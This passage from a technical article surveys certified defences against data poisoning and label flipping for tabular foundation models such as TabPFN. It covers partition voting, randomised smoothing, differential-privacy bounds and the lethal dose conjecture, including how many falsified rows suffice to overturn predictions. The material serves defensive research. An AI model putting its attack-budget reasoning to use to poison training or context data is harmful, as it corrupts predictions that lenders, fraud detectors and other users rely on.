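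*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version of partition voting that reuses each row in several classifiers and gives stronger certificates. Researchers have since applied the method to other models that learn from examples. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026), the model writes a program from a few input–output pairs, and the method fails once false pairs determine the result of the vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the method to language models that generate text.

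No one seems to have published such a certificate for a tabular foundation model by early December 2026. The closest experiment is a privacy test by Wahdany and colleagues, who divided a context among several copies of TabPFN and took a noisy vote among them on each query. Balanced accuracy was 61.3 per cent under a loose privacy setting, compared with 76.7 per cent for an undivided context without noise. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller contexts.

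*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) raises a common objection to partition voting, which is that it can mean training and storing thousands of models. In-context learning avoids this objection because a tabular foundation model needs no training for each part. Attention over 50 small contexts also takes less computation than attention over one large context.

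The loss of accuracy would depend on the table. *Chunked TabPFN* (2025) describes tests on 15 large datasets with contexts beyond 10,000 rows. As the context grew, the model kept improving on seven of them, levelled off early on another seven, and became slightly worse on one. An operator could split a very large table with little loss of accuracy if the model levels off early on it. However, splitting a 2,400-row context into 50 parts leaves 48 rows in each. In the card-fraud dataset, where each context has four fraudulent transactions, at least 46 parts would contain no fraud at all. The vote would then nearly always be "legitimate", and the certificate would show that it withstands many wrong labels even though it is useless for detecting fraud.

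### Voting over random relabellings

Instead of dividing the rows, an operator can make many predictions from the whole table with different random errors in the labels. This is *randomised smoothing* over labels, which Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, developed for two-class predictions as follows:

1. Flip each label independently with probability q.
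2. Make a prediction from the relabelled table.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the most common prediction. Call its share of the results p.

If an attacker falsifies r labels, the random relabellings of the false table still resemble those of the true one, because the noise sometimes makes or undoes the same changes. The researchers measure the difference between the two sets of relabellings by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). From this they derive that the winner cannot change if

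r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)]

With q = 0.3, the formula certifies one flip if p is 0.9, four if p is 0.99 and eight if p is 0.999. With q = 0.1, it certifies only one flip even if p is 0.999. More noise makes the two tables harder to distinguish, but it also makes the predictions less consistent, so the best q depends on the data. If a single row decides the prediction, p is 1 − q and the formula certifies nothing.

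For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a lower bound for p directly, without random sampling, because the prediction is a sum of the labels with fixed weights. They tested this on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, using features from a network trained on neither class. Flipping at most 23 labels per prediction was enough to overturn more than 99 per cent of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent against 23 flips.

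That result used q = 0.0001. At this noise level, certifying 23 flips with the formula requires the winner to lose in fewer than one in 10¹⁸⁴ relabellings. A calculation can prove this for fixed weights, but no amount of sampling could.

A tabular foundation model has no fixed weights, so its operator would have to estimate p by sampling. Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.999 would require about 6,900 runs that all give the same answer. At one second per run, each query would take nearly two hours, and the result would certify eight flips if q is 0.3. The prediction would also have to stay the same under almost all random noise at that level.

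### What differential privacy implies

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. It is meant to prevent attacks that infer whether a record is in the data, but it also limits the effect of a false record. Jia and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues with showing that private learning algorithms therefore have certified accuracy under poisoning.

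A differentially private system adds random noise to its calculations, so each label has some probability of being the output. In the standard definition, adding or removing one row can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If the wrong label has probability b on the clean table, then after k changes its probability is at most about

b × e^(kε)

Suppose b is 5 per cent. With ε = 1, the limit is 14 per cent after one change and 37 per cent after two. After three changes it exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything. With ε = 10, it exceeds 100 per cent after just one change.

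This is a serious problem for TabPATE, Wahdany and colleagues' private version of TabPFN. At ε = 10, its balanced accuracy was 71.2 per cent, but it had no guaranteed protection against poisoning. Lowering ε to 1 gave some protection but reduced accuracy to 55.6 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. A label flip also counts as two changes under TabPATE's definition, because it removes one row and adds another. Still, TabPATE was built for privacy, and its actual resistance to poisoning may well be higher than this bound.

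*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivTab, a tabular foundation model with a more useful guarantee. PrivTab compresses the context into a noisy summary and makes every prediction from that summary. It replaces softmax attention with a sum in which each row's contribution has a fixed maximum size, then adds enough noise to hide any one contribution. The model therefore limits each row's contribution and summarizes the context before the labels of different rows can interact.

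PrivTab states its privacy level as a number μ. Detecting that one row has changed is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a variance of one. For k changed rows, the second mean becomes kμ. The wrong label's probability is then at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + kμ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A flip counts as one change here. If b is again 5 per cent, the formula gives the largest number of flips that leave the wrong label below 50 per cent:

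| Privacy level μ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips withstood | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

However, a lower μ requires more noise, which makes it less likely that the wrong label's probability is only 5 per cent. An operator could estimate the wrong label's probability by generating many summaries, each taking roughly 10 milliseconds.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested all six levels on 33 datasets. They report accuracy relative to other models rather than as a percentage. At levels below about 0.6, PrivTab outperformed private logistic regression and a private neural network, but the neural network caught up when privacy was weaker. They too built their model for privacy and did not test poisoning. Their main benchmark rescaled the features without privacy protection. This does not affect label flipping, but a guarantee against inserted rows would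 not cover the rescaling.

Theoretical work on poisoning has reached a similar conclusion. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that minimising the error under attack amounts to finding a learning method whose predictions are stable when rows change. Its solution is a randomised method based on the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy.

### When the true and forged tables look the same

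No certificate can cover an attack if the altered table could have come from either of two opposite sets of true labels. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans, of which 20 went to a rare type of applicant, and the other loans reveal nothing about this type. All 20 were repaid, but an attacker changes ten of them to "defaulted". If all 20 had defaulted and the attacker had changed the other ten to "repaid", the table would be identical. Any method that uses only the table would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Only information from outside the table, such as payment records, could show which case is true.

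Wang, Levine and Feizi prove a general version of this argument in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). Let δ be the total variation distance between two possible sources of data, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An attacker can make a table of N rows from one source indistinguishable from a table from the other by changing δN rows on average. In the example, one loan in 500 belongs to the rare type, so δ is 0.002 and the attacker has to change 20 loans.

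They also prove that using clean data to distinguish the two sources takes a number of rows at least proportional to 1/δ, which is 500 in the example. A much smaller sample would probably contain no applicant of the rare type. When the right answer is harder to learn from clean data, it takes fewer false rows to hide it.

The lethal dose conjecture extends this relationship to classification in general. Let n be the number of clean rows that the most data-efficient method needs to predict a particular query's label with a set reliability. The conjecture is that an attacker can reduce any method's prediction to guessing by changing on the order of N/n rows. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove rows. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore the data, since a model that always predicts "repaid" is immune to poisoning.

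Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in three cases:

- *Known groups with unknown names.* The method can already sort the rows into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to which group. It needs at least on the order of k clean rows, and falsifying about 1/k of the table defeats it.
- *Pure memorisation.* There are m unrelated inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. The two quantities are on the order of m and 1/m.
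- *Round clusters.* Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The number of clean rows needed and the share of false rows tolerated are again inversely proportional.

The general conjecture is unproved, and even if true it would give only the order of magnitude. It also applies to only one query at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overstate the danger to overall accuracy, because the false rows that overturn one prediction may not overturn another.

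If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. With about n rows in each part, there are N/n parts, and a clear majority withstands wrong labels in a fixed fraction of them. The main way to improve the defence is then to use a predictor that needs fewer rows. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the image classifiers on altered copies of their pictures, which roughly doubled the attack size that the vote withstood on CIFAR-10 at similar accuracy. They also showed that partition voting becomes about as robust as the votes of Jia and colleagues when each part uses a radius vote on the same image features. The advantage of Jia and colleagues' votes therefore seems to come from needing less data.

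Tabular foundation models are good candidates for this role because they predict well from small tables. In Alparslan's experiment, three false copies were usually enough to overturn a TabPFN-3.5 prediction. If the model could predict a particular query reliably from 48 rows, the conjectured limit for a 2,400-row context would be on the order of 50 false rows, and a partitioned context might withstand far more than three. If it needed all 2,400 rows, the limit would be on the order of one, and no method that relies on the table alone could protect the prediction.
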